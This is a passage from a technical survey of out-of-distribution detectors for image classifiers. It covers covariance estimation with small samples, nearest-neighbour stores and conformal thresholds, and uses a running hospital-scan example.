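If the hospital labelled 200 scans of each disease and used the same 2,000 scans to set the threshold, the detector would reject almost every new patient. Scans held out from fitting would give a suitable threshold, because the inflation affects them and new patients' scans alike.

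ViM has a similar problem, although it doesn't invert the covariance matrix. The features of N images span at most N directions. If the user keeps more than N directions, the images used for fitting all lie inside the subspace and have zero residuals, while new ID images have nonzero ones.

### What happens to the ranking

Small samples can change the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, because the errors in the estimated variances differ between directions. Multiplying every distance by the same factor would change neither. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 5,000 samples per class, the estimated variances along the covariance matrix's principal directions range from about 0.81 to 1.21. With 100 per class, they range from 0.08 to 2.96, so the inverse matrix gives one direction 37 times as much weight as another that is equally informative.

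This extra noise widens the spread of the distances more than it widens the gap between ID and OOD inputs. When *d* is large and the OOD inputs are a shifted copy of an ID class, the ratio of the gap to the spread is multiplied by about √(1 − *d*/*v*).

For 512 activations, ten classes and a shift of eight standard deviations, the AUROC would be about 91% with the true covariance, 90% with a covariance estimated from 500 samples per class, 87% with 200, 82% with 100 and 69% with 60. Small samples therefore harm the ranking much less than the threshold. At 200 samples per class, the AUROC is only four points lower, but a threshold set on the fitting images is already useless.

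### Experiments with different sample sizes

Lee and colleagues (2018) varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images and found that their detector kept a high AUROC while the softmax score and ODIN got worse. But they retrained the network each time, so the experiment doesn't show how many samples a user needs to fit the detector to a network that is already trained.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated the effect of sample size with simulated data. They drew ID samples from a Gaussian with 2,000 independent features and OOD samples from the same Gaussian shifted by eight standard deviations. They then fitted a mean and covariance to ID samples and measured the separation between new ID and OOD samples with Welch's *t*, a statistic that compares two averages. Welch's *t* rose from 39 with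 5,000 fitting samples to 154 with 50,000.

The increase exaggerates the benefit of more data, because the researchers also increased the number of test samples, which raises Welch's *t* on its own. Correcting for this gives AUROCs of about 71% and 75%, assuming equal numbers of ID and OOD test samples. Both closely match the √(1 − *d*/*v*) rule. Even the true covariance would give only 76%, because a shift of eight is small compared with the random variation across 2,000 features. Most of the difficulty in this simulation would therefore remain with unlimited data, although Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that estimation error makes near-OOD samples indistinguishable from ID ones.

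A second simulation used two classes of 1,000 samples each. At 2,000 dimensions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance with shared covariance fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while a method based on neighbouring samples stayed above 80%. Here *v* was 1,998, just below the number of dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix had no true inverse. With 10,000 samples per class, the Mahalanobis distance performed much closer to the neighbour method.

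They also tested four versions of the distance on real networks. The CIFAR-10 network had 2,048 activations and 5,000 training images per class, and the CIFAR-100 network had 1,664 activations and 500 images per class.

| ID set and OOD set | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared covariance | Covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
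| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 |

*AUROC in %.*

The shared covariance performs worst on both near-OOD pairs, but too few samples can't be the main reason. On CIFAR-10, Maciejewski and colleagues estimated it from 50,000 images, which is enough to keep about 98% of the separation under the Gaussian rule. The Gaussian model probably fits these activations badly, and more ID data wouldn't fix that.

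Work on text classifiers tests small calibration sets more directly. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) covers systems that sort users' requests by intent, such as checking a balance or booking a flight. With five examples per intent, the plain covariance did worse than corrected versions on every dataset. With ten examples for each of the 150 intents in the CLINC150 dataset, the plain covariance became competitive.

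The degrees of freedom explain this change well. With five examples per intent, *v* is 600, below the 768 dimensions of the text features, and with ten it rises to 1,350. The number of classes matters for the same reason. The corrected estimate had a large advantage with few intents, which disappeared as the number grew because each added intent contributed samples to the shared covariance.

Few comparable experiments have been done on recent image networks. Müller and Hein estimated their statistics from more than a million ImageNet images. For a SwinV2-B with 1,024 activations, the Gaussian formula suggests that far fewer would be enough. Using ten images for each of the 1,000 classes would raise the expected squared distance by about 24%, while with two per class the covariance matrix could not be inverted. But these networks' activations are far from Gaussian, especially before normalization,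 so only an experiment could confirm these numbers.

### Shrinkage and simpler models

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes helps when samples are scarce, because it multiplies the number of samples used to estimate the matrix by the number of classes (*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, 2019). When this isn't enough, the user can correct the matrix or estimate fewer parameters.

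Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ)Σ̂ + λ*s*I

Here Σ̂ is the estimated covariance, *s* is its average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage raises the small variances and lowers the large ones. In the example with 100 samples per class, λ = 0.5 narrows the range of variances from 0.08–2.96 to 0.54–1.98. The most heavily weighted direction then gets about four times as much weight as the least, instead of 37 times. For any λ above zero, the shrunken matrix has an inverse even when *v* is below *d*.

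The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates λ from the samples, so it needs no OOD data. It was one of the corrections that beat the plain covariance in the five-example text experiment. *SSD* (2021) applies shrinkage to an even smaller set, one or five OOD images per class, and adds altered copies of each image. Altered copies of ID images could help in the same way, but copies of one scan show little about how patients differ.

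Rajasekaran and colleagues standardize each feature, then add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance. A constant of 1 worked well on all their datasets and, apart from an overall factor of two, is equivalent to shrinkage with λ = 0.5. They compared constants by AUROC on test sets, so the choice depended on OOD images, but its success across datasets makes it a reasonable default.

A diagonal covariance keeps each unit's variance and ignores all correlations, so it needs very few samples. With ten samples per class and ten classes, the typical error in a variance is about 15%, and the average inflation from the variances is only 2%. But the detector can't detect inputs that are unusual only because they break the correlations between units. When Maciejewski and colleagues gave half of their 2,000 simulated ID features a correlation of 0.5 and left the OOD features uncorrelated, the AUROC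 with the full covariance rose from about 75% to almost 100%.

Euclidean distance also drops the variances, so it needs only the class means. It did worse than Mahalanobis distance in Lee and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but it has the highest AUROC on three of the four pairs in the table above. A user with few samples therefore loses less detection performance by choosing it than they would expect from the theory.

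The user can also reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. If the hospital kept the 50 directions in which its unlabelled scans vary most, 20 labelled scans per disease would give a usable covariance, although the expected squared distance would be about 44% too high. However, this reduction discards the directions that ViM uses to find OOD inputs. Rajasekaran and colleagues instead keep only the largest and smallest value entering each activation layer, so a network with 17 such layers has 34 features instead of several hundred. They report that this version is accurate on many far-OOD sets but unsatisfactory on near-OOD ones.

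Outliers among the ID samples cause a separate problem. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) shows that they can increase the estimated variance in some directions, which makes the distance less sensitive to OOD inputs there. A single outlier has more influence among 100 scans than among 50,000. Statisticians often use robust estimators, which give outliers less weight, but the one that Maciejewski and colleagues tried widened the gap between the samples used for fitting and new ones.

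### Rare classes

A calibration set can be large overall and still contain very few examples of one class. A hospital might have thousands of scans for nine diseases and five for the tenth. Its estimate of the shared covariance would be accurate, but its estimate of the rare class's mean would not.

For a class with *n*_c samples, error in the estimated mean multiplies a new input's expected squared distance by 1 + 1/*n*_c. With 512 activations and an accurate covariance, a threshold that accepts 95% of new inputs from a common class would accept about 93% from a class with 100 samples, 80% from one with 20, and 10% from one with five. Real distances usually vary more than Gaussian ones, so acceptance should fall less abruptly, but the detector would still tend to reject patients with the rarest disease.

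Dividing each class's squared distance by 1 + 1/*n*_c corrects its average, but the detector then accepts more OOD inputs near rare classes because their means are still uncertain. If a class has no samples, the classifier's weight vector for that class can provide a rough direction in place of the mean.

The shared covariance may also fit a rare class poorly, because it is an average weighted by the number of samples in each class. Müller and Hein found that rejections were spread unevenly across classes even on ImageNet, whose classes are similar in size. At a threshold accepting 95% of ID images, the SwinV2-B detector rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes. If rejections were equally likely in every class, they would cover about 900. Normalizing the activations raised the number of classes with rejected images to 728.

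Lee and colleagues give a procedure for adding a new class to a fitted detector. The user computes the new class's mean and covariance from its own samples, then updates the shared covariance as if every class had the same number of samples. This is risky for a rare disease. Five scans vary in only four directions, yet as the eleventh class they would get one eleventh of the weight. If the other variances were all 1, the update would raise the variance in those four directions about tenfold and make the detector nearly insensitive to differences along them. Weighting the new covariance by the class's number of samples avoids this. With only five scans, the hospital could also add the mean and leave the covariance unchanged.

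## Stored training examples

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a class well only if its activations are roughly Gaussian, and activations often aren't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied a statistical test for normality to a network's activations, and every class failed the test.

Detectors in the fourth grade store the activations of individual ID examples and measure how close a new input's activations are to them. They make no assumption about the shape of the ID region. The hospital wouldn't have to label its scans, but it would have to keep a vector from each one.

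### The nearest-neighbour detector

The detector works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and divide each penultimate activation vector by its length.
2. Store the resulting vectors.
3. Normalize a new input's vector in the same way, and compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
4. The score is minus the distance to the *k*-th closest one.

With *k* = 1, one odd training image is enough to give a high score to any OOD input that resembles it. With a larger *k*, an input needs several stored examples nearby to get a high score.

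Normalization is essential: without it, the FPR95 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 61 points higher, and the detector accepted nearly every OOD image. ID images tend to produce longer activation vectors than OOD images, so two ID vectors can be far apart even when they point in almost the same direction. Suppose a stored example is (4, 0), a new ID input is (10, 1) and an OOD input is (1, 2). The ID input is 6.1 away from the stored example, and the OOD input is only 3.6 away. After normalization, the ID input is closer, at 0.10 compared with 1.05 for the OOD input.

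In 2022, the main alternative to the detector was Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues compared the two on the same ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual cross-entropy loss.

| OOD set | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.24 | 27.97 |
| LSUN | 67.73 | 18.50 |
| iSUN | 6.02 | 24.68 |
| Textures | 23.21 | 26.74 |
| Places365 | 83.50 | 47.84 |
| Average | 37.94 | 29.15 |

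*FPR95 in %, with k = 50.*

Mahalanobis distance has the lower FPR95 on three of the five sets, but nearest-neighbour distance has the better average because Mahalanobis distance performs badly on LSUN and Places365. Normalization may also explain part of the gap, since Müller and Hein later found that it improves Mahalanobis distance on most networks.

Two papers disagree on whether nearest-neighbour distance or Mahalanobis distance works better with a ViT-B/16. Sun and colleagues, using a network trained on ImageNet, report an average FPR95 of 38.0% for nearest-neighbour distance and 63.2% for Mahalanobis distance. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report 54.5% for nearest-neighbour distance and 39.3% for Mahalanobis distance. They used one more OOD set, and their network may have been trained differently.

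In recent comparisons, nearest-neighbour distance performs well but is not among the best detectors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it mostly beat the energy score but never beat ClaFR. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, SCALE ranked above it on average.

### Smaller stores

Storing the whole training set may not be necessary. Sun and colleagues compared ImageNet's full training set with random subsets containing 1%, 10% and 50% of its images. For each set, they tried ten values of *k* between 1 and 5,000. They used a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss.

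The lowest FPR95 was similar for all four stores, but the *k* that achieved it varied. The best *k* was 1,000 with the full training set and 10 with 1% of it. The table gives the results at these two sizes, along with those for an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Training loss | Store | *k* | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 100% | 1,000 | 38.47 | 90.91 |
| Contrastive | 1% | 10 | 39.18 | 90.55 |
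| Cross-entropy | 100% | 1,000 | 54.68 | 84.37 |
| Cross-entropy | 1% | 10 | 54.32 | 84.59 |

*Averages over four OOD sets, in %.*

Discarding 99% of the stored examples lowers detection performance by less than a point on either network. The training loss matters far more, but a user who receives a trained network can't change it.

### Why *k* has to shrink with the store

Suppose ID inputs have probability density *p* around a new input. A small ball of radius *r* around that input then contains a fraction of about *pcr*ᴰ of the ID distribution, where D is the number of dimensions in which the activations vary and *c* is a constant. Out of *n* stored examples, about *npcr*ᴰ should fall inside the ball. The *k*-th neighbour lies where this number reaches *k*, so its distance is about

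*r*ₖ = (*k* / (*npc*))^(1/D)

*k* and *n* appear only as the ratio *k*/*n*, so cutting the store to a hundredth and dividing *k* by 100 leaves the distances about the same. Sun and colleagues prove a related result in which the ideal threshold also depends on *k*/*n*.

If the user left *k* at 1,000 and kept only 1% of ImageNet, the ratio of *k* to stored images would rise from about 1/1,300 to 1/13. Each class would have about 13 stored images, so most of the thousand nearest neighbours of any ID image would belong to other classes. The distance would then be a poor measure of whether the image resembles its own class.

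A smaller *k* makes the score noisier, because the number of stored examples in a ball varies randomly by about √*k*. The detector's implicit density estimate therefore has a typical error of 3% for *k* = 1,000 and 32% for *k* = 10. Even the larger error is small compared with the density differences the detector has to detect. If D is 20, an input whose *k*-th neighbour is 30% farther away lies in a region about 190 times less dense.

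The experiment doesn't cover users with very few samples, since one per cent of ImageNet is about 12,800 images. With 50 scans, the hospital couldn't bring *k*/*n* below 1/50, which is 20 times the ratio that Sun and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. If D is again 20, the distances for ID inputs would be about 16% longer, while those for distant OOD inputs would hardly change. The hospital might still detect far-OOD scans, but it would have a smaller margin for separating near-OOD ones, and *k* = 1 would give the noisiest score.

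The user also needs some ID samples outside the store. A stored image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, so it can't show how far new ID inputs will be from the store unless the search skips it. *FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) splits the ID data into thirds, using one as the store, another to learn what neighbour statistics look like for ID inputs, and the last for testing. The method needs no class labels, but with 60 scans it would leave only 20 in the store. Three of its four statistics also depend on distances between test inputs, so it can't score a single scan on its own.

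### Nearest-neighbour guidance

Nearest-neighbour guidance, or NNGuide, combines stored examples with a score from the classifier's output, normally the energy score. Park and colleagues argue that the energy score can be too high for inputs far from all ID data, while nearest-neighbour distance can miss OOD inputs in the small gaps between classes.

For each stored example *i*, NNGuide keeps the normalized activations and the energy score *s*ᵢ. It scores a new input with energy *s* as

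*S*(*x*) = *s* × the average of *s*ᵢ cos θᵢ over the *k* largest values

where θᵢ is the angle between the activations of the input and those of example *i*. Suppose two stored images have energies of 20 and 10, and their cosines with a new input are 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 12 and 9, so with *k* = 1 the method uses the first image, although the second is closer. This makes NNGuide favour stored images that the network recognized confidently and ignore unusual ones. It doesn't need labels.

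Park and colleagues stored a random 1% of the training set and set *k* to 10.

| Dataset and network | Energy | Nearest neighbour | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 88.7 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 38.4 | 54.5 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet, RegNet | 24.7 | 31.3 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 64.6 |

*Average FPR95 over five OOD sets, in %.*

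NNGuide beats both of the methods it combines on every network, though only slightly on CIFAR-100. Much of the improvement comes from the stored energies. Removing them raised the FPR95 on ResNet-50 from 27.8% to 36.2%.

The size of the store also mattered little in these experiments. Park and colleagues varied it from 0.5% to 100% of ImageNet and found a consistent pattern across sizes, with similar results for any *k* of at least 10. Even the smallest store held about 6,400 images.

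Another experiment tested whether stored examples remain useful when ID inputs change slightly. It kept the stored ImageNet images but took the ID test images from ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs of the same classes. On ResNet-50, NNGuide's FPR95 rose by three points and the energy score's by almost five. This is reassuring for a hospital whose new scans differ slightly from its old ones, although the FPR95 threshold was set on the new images, so the experiment didn't test a threshold set on the old ones.

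### One pattern per class

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization with Modern Hopfield Energy* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents two versions of a detector based on a model of associative memory, which compares an input with stored patterns. The full version, HE, compares each input with all the stored activations of a single class. The simplified version, SHE, uses the average of those activations instead, so it stores only one vector per class.

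SHE's score is the inner product of the new input's activations and the average activations for the predicted class. In pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection, the averages include only correctly classified images, so the user needs labels (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she*). There are no settings to tune.

SHE belongs with the class-mean detectors in the third grade, despite the term "stored patterns", because its storage doesn't grow with the number of images. It needs no covariance matrix, so it avoids the worst problems of small samples. An error in a class's average should mostly shift the scores of all inputs assigned to that class in the same direction. With few examples, the detector might therefore reject too many patients with one disease and too few with another.

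SHE also treats activation length differently from nearest-neighbour distance. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that neither HE nor SHE normalizes the activations. Doubling an input's activations therefore doubles its SHE score. This helps if ID inputs have longer activation vectors than OOD inputs, but it could hurt on networks like the SwinV2-B, where the length varies a lot among ID images.

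Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index*, store even less. They keep one mean for all the ID samples, the length of the longest vector, and the share of samples whose length falls in each of 100 intervals. An input gets a low score if its vector is far from the mean, is short, or has a length that is rare among the samples.

Their experiments are among the few with very small samples. On CIFAR-10, using ten images per class (100 in total), they report an average AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 92.3% for the energy score and 90.5% for Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100, also with ten images per class, the figures were 93.5%, 80.4% and 84.9%. The five OOD sets included none of the usual near-OOD sets, so the results don't show whether so few images are enough to detect subtle differences.

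In a harder test, Fu and colleagues treated one CIFAR-10 class as ID and the other nine as OOD, and worked directly with the pixels. The average AUROC rose only from 67.2% with 100 images to 68.0% with 5,000, because the summary was too simple to benefit from more data.

### Neighbours combined with Mahalanobis distance

COMBOOD, from Rajasekaran and colleagues, adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour part uses normalized penultimate activations, while the Mahalanobis part uses only the extreme values from each activation layer. The combined score is

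*S*(*x*) = −√*d* × log(neighbour distance) − ½ × (Mahalanobis distance)²

leaving out a constant that is the same for every input. With 512 activations, a neighbour distance that is 10% longer lowers the score by about 2.2. There is no weight to tune.

COMBOOD stores everything the nearest-neighbour detector stores, plus a mean and covariance matrix, which take up little space. The neighbour search needs no labels, unlike the Mahalanobis calculation.

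| ID set | OOD sets | Mahalanobis part | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 70.8 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet | Near | 62.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet | Far | 88.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

*AUROC in %. The ImageNet groups follow the first version of OpenOOD, which counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD.*

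The combination improves on nearest-neighbour distance in five of the six rows, mostly by small amounts. The largest gains are on SVHN, where the Mahalanobis part is excellent by itself. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, that part is weak and lowers the combined score.

Rajasekaran and colleagues also tested COMBOOD on scanned documents, with 1,000 training images. It misjudged 39 of 500 test images, compared with 79 for nearest-neighbour distance. This suggests that a store of 1,000 can be useful, but they didn't vary its size. In principle, a smaller store should affect COMBOOD about as much as it affects its nearest-neighbour part. If every neighbour distance grows by the same factor, taking the logarithm shifts all inputs equally, so their ranking stays the same.

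### Compressing the store

One reason to compress a full store of training examples is its size. The simplest way is to keep a random subset, which preserves the proportions of the original data, as the *k*/*n* argument requires.

Another option is to group the stored vectors into clusters and keep one prototype for each. *PaAno+* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in time series, keeps the real example closest to each cluster's centre. Compressing the store to 10% of its size barely changed the method's accuracy, and performance remained stable at 1%. Replacing ActSub's stored activations with cluster centres caused a similarly small loss in performance.

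A coreset is a subset chosen to cover the whole set. The usual method starts with one example and repeatedly adds the example that is farthest from its nearest chosen example. For example, if five stored examples lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line and the method starts at 0, it adds 10 and then 3. Systems that detect defects in manufactured products often use this approach, and *StructCore* (2026) gives 1% and 10% as typical coreset sizes.

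*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) processes the data in chunks, selects representatives from each, then merges and reduces the selections. The hospital could process its archive this way without holding vectors from every scan in memory at once.

However, coresets lose information about density. The farthest-point method spreads the examples it selects evenly, so a region with thousands of ID examples may keep no more of them than a region with ten. The distance to the *k*-th neighbour then no longer reflects how common similar inputs are, and typical ID inputs can look more isolated than they are.

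*LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defects in battery electrodes, measured this loss. With 5% of the store, ordinary farthest-point selection had an FPR95 of 60.4%, while a version that also favoured dense regions had 54.3%. The second result also beat keeping the full store, since the best FPR95 for ordinary selection at any size tested, including the full store, was 56.6%.

These industrial systems store a vector for each patch of an image, so one image can provide hundreds of vectors. A system that keeps 1% of them may still have some from every image, but keeping 1% of the hospital's scans would discard 99 patients out of 100.

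### Rare classes in the store

A random subset can leave out a rare class entirely. If a hospital has 100 scans of a disease and keeps a random 1% of its archive, there is a 37% chance that it keeps none of the 100. With five scans, the chance is 95%. If none are kept, a new scan of that disease would be far from every stored example, and the detector would probably reject it.

Storing every training example doesn't fully solve the problem, because *k* may exceed the size of the class. Suppose the hospital stores 9,000 scans, five of which show the rare disease, and sets *k* to 9 to get a ratio of 1/1,000. The ninth neighbour of a new patient with that disease must show a different disease. Lowering *k* to 5 or less would help these patients but make the scores noisier for everyone else.

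*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) lists a variant that searches only the stored examples of the predicted class, but this variant doesn't avoid the problem. The same *k* would be a tiny fraction of a common class's examples and most of a rare class's, so the user would have to set *k* separately for each class.

Farthest-point selection is better at keeping rare classes because their examples tend to be far from the rest. In the example above, it keeps the isolated point at 10, which a random choice of three points would miss 40% of the time. But it would also keep that point if it were a corrupted scan, and OOD inputs near it would then get high scores. *TailedCore* (2025) addresses both rare classes and contaminated training data in industrial inspection.

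If the hospital has labels, it can keep every scan of the rare disease and a random sample of the others. The rare disease would then be overrepresented, so the detector would accept more OOD scans that resemble it. But the detector would no longer reject patients' scans just because their disease is uncommon.

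## Choosing the threshold and the tuning settings

Every detector described so far, including the sample-free ones, still needs a threshold.

### Guessing a threshold

A good threshold may be impossible to guess from the network alone, even for a score that seems to have a natural one. The maximum softmax probability, for example, always lies between 0 and 1, so the hospital might reject any scan whose top probability is below 50%. The percentiles that Begon and Geurts report for a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 suggest that this would work badly. At least three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet images, which are OOD for this network, had a top probability above 66%, so a 50% threshold would have accepted them. A threshold of 98.6% would have rejected about three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet images and still accepted more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images.

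### How precisely a sample fixes the threshold

The usual procedure is to collect *n* ID inputs not used to train the network or fit the detector, sort their scores, and set the threshold τ to the *k*-th smallest.

If a new ID input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all *n* + 1 scores, so it is among the *k* lowest with probability *k*/(*n* + 1). For a 5% target and 99 scans, the hospital would use the fifth-lowest score.

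This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. The one it did collect gives some particular rejection rate *P*, the share of future ID inputs that score below τ. To find how *P* varies, let F(*s*) be the share of ID inputs that score below *s*. If the scores are continuous, F converts them into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. *P* is then F(τ), the *k*-th smallest of *n* independent uniform numbers, which has a known distribution:

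*P* ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*)

Its mean is *m* = *k*/(*n* + 1) and its standard deviation is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 2)).

| ID samples *n* | *k* | Standard deviation of *P* | 90% range of *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 4.8 points | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 99 | 5 | 2.2 points | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 50 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 500 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

*Share of future ID inputs rejected, for a target of 5%.*

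These figures don't depend on the detector's score or the number of activations in the network. With 19 scans, the hospital has a 14% chance of setting a threshold that rejects more than a tenth of its ID patients, and with 99 scans the chance falls to 2.5%. Halving the error takes about four times as many scans.

An imprecise threshold also changes how many OOD inputs get through. Suppose ID and OOD scores both have Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD mean is 2 lower. The AUROC is 92%, and a threshold that rejects exactly 5% of ID inputs accepts 36% of OOD inputs. With 99 calibration samples, thresholds within the 90% range would accept between 26% and 52% of OOD inputs. The AUROC reported in a benchmark would be the same for all of them.

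Like the earlier estimate for percentiles, this calculation assumes independent samples, so repeated scans of one patient add little.

### Conformal p-values

The same procedure can produce a p-value for each input instead of a plain yes or no. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it as

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ *S*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

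If three of 99 calibration scans score no higher than a new scan, the new scan's p-value is 4/100. Rejecting scans with a p-value of at most 5% is the same as setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest calibration score. AdaSCALE computes a similar rank but uses it to choose a scaling percentile.

With *n* calibration scans, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). With 18 scans it is 5.3%, so a detector with a 5% target could never reject anything. The minimum is 19 scans for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

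A p-value of 4% means that few ID scans score as low as this one, not that the scan has a 4% chance of being ID. The guarantee only limits how often ID inputs are rejected, so even random scores would satisfy it, though they can't distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. If a thousand hospitals each calibrated a detector with 99 scans, their average rejection rate would be 5%, but about 50 hospitals would reject more than 9% of their ID patients. Each hospital would keep using its own calibration set, so a high rejection rate would not fall as more patients arrived. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows with simulated data that the average guarantee described individual calibration sets of 1,000 samples well but was no longer a useful guide for sets of 100.

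Bates and colleagues therefore propose adjusted p-values that are valid for the user's particular set with a chosen probability, such as 95%, at every threshold at once. A user who needs only one threshold can get a similar guarantee from the Beta distribution by choosing a smaller *k*. To be 95% sure of rejecting no more than 5% of ID inputs, the hospital needs at least 59 scans. With 59, it would use the lowest score as the threshold. With 99 it could use the second-lowest, and with 999 the 39th-lowest.

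The extra certainty lets more OOD inputs pass, because these thresholds are lower than the one that rejects 5% of ID inputs on average. They reject on average 1.7%, 2.0% and 3.9%. With a larger calibration set, the hospital can keep the guarantee and miss fewer OOD inputs.

### Combining p-values

Scores from different detectors have different ranges, but their p-values share one scale, so a user can run several detectors and compare the results. The simplest valid rule for *m* detectors rejects an input if its smallest p-value is at most 5%/*m*. This works however the detectors are related, but it needs more calibration data. With three detectors, the cutoff is 1.67%, which takes at least 59 calibration samples instead of the 19 needed for one detector.

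In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) studied 28 scores and report that combining complementary ones improved detection considerably. They describe an earlier method that computes conformal p-values from several scores, including Mahalanobis distance and energy, and corrects for multiple tests. One of their own methods is a majority vote, in which each detector has its own threshold and a tie counts as OOD.

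A vote may not have the same rejection rate as its members. If three detectors each reject 5% of ID inputs independently, a majority vote rejects only 0.7%. Two such detectors reject almost 10% if a tie counts as a rejection, because either one can then reject an input alone. Setting a threshold for the combined rule on held-out ID samples avoids this problem. Novello and colleagues use separate groups of ID samples to calibrate a combination, choose between combinations, and run the final test.

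Combining p-values across inputs is riskier. The hospital might want to know whether a day's scans include anything OOD. Fisher's method tests for this by adding the logarithms of the p-values, but it assumes the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values aren't, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set makes one ID scan look unusual, it tends to make other ID scans look unusual too.

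Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two such p-values is only 1/(*n* + 2), but its effect grows with the number of inputs tested together. When a large batch contains three times as many inputs as the calibration set, Fisher's method with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm for 20.5% of purely ID batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged, remains valid on average.

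### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs overall may reject far more than 5% of some groups. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studies this in networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. The paper's score is a Mahalanobis distance computed from the activations inside the box.

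They divided the boxes into eight groups, by four levels of size and by whether the box touches the edge of the image. Within each group, they replaced the raw score with a conformal p-value. The table compares this with using one set of reference scores for all boxes.

| Reference scores | False alarms, PASCAL-VOC | AUROC, PASCAL-VOC | False alarms, BDD100K | AUROC, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
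| One set for all boxes | 0.05–20.1 | 74.2 | 0.0–36.6 | 94.4 |
| One per size | 2.5–6.3 | 91.8 | 3.4–36.2 | 96.2 |
| One per size and edge contact | 0.8–7.4 | 91.8 | 2.6–5.3 | 95.9 |

*False alarms are the lowest and highest shares of ID boxes rejected in any stratum, for a target of 5%. PASCAL-VOC contains everyday photographs and BDD100K driving scenes. All figures in %.*

Lee, Park and Kang explain the change in AUROC with an example. Suppose small ID boxes have an average distance of 10, large ones average 0, and OOD boxes of either size are 2 farther out. A single threshold that accepts 95% of all ID boxes rejects 10% of the small ones and none of the large ones. It also misses every large OOD box, because a distance of 2 is well below the small ID boxes' average of 10. Comparing boxes only with others of their own size raises the AUROC from 71% to 92%.

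Separate comparisons don't always improve the AUROC. With another network on BDD100K, the full method lowered it from 95.8% to 94.4%. About a third of the OOD boxes touched the edge, compared with 2.7% of the ID boxes, so edge contact had been helping the single threshold detect OOD objects.

Each added property multiplies the number of strata and leaves fewer samples in each. On BDD100K, the small boxes away from the edge had 44,333 reference scores, while the two strata of the largest boxes had 68 and 97. Neither of those two could reject anything at a 1% target, which takes at least 99 scores. At a 5% target, the standard deviation of the rejection rate is 2.4 percentage points with 68 scores and 0.1 with 44,333. These figures assume that boxes from the same photograph are independent, so the true errors may be larger.

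If the hospital set ten thresholds using 99 scans each, it would need 990 scans, and each threshold would have an error of about 2.2 points. A single threshold set using all 990 scans would have an error of 0.7 points. A disease with five scans couldn't have its own 5% threshold.

Unlike box size, a patient's disease is also not known in advance. The hospital could group scans by the network's predicted disease, which needs no labels, but the guarantee would then cover scans predicted to show a disease, not patients who have it. If the network misclassifies most cases of a rare disease as a common one, the detector could still reject most of those patients' scans.

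### Training examples as a calibration set

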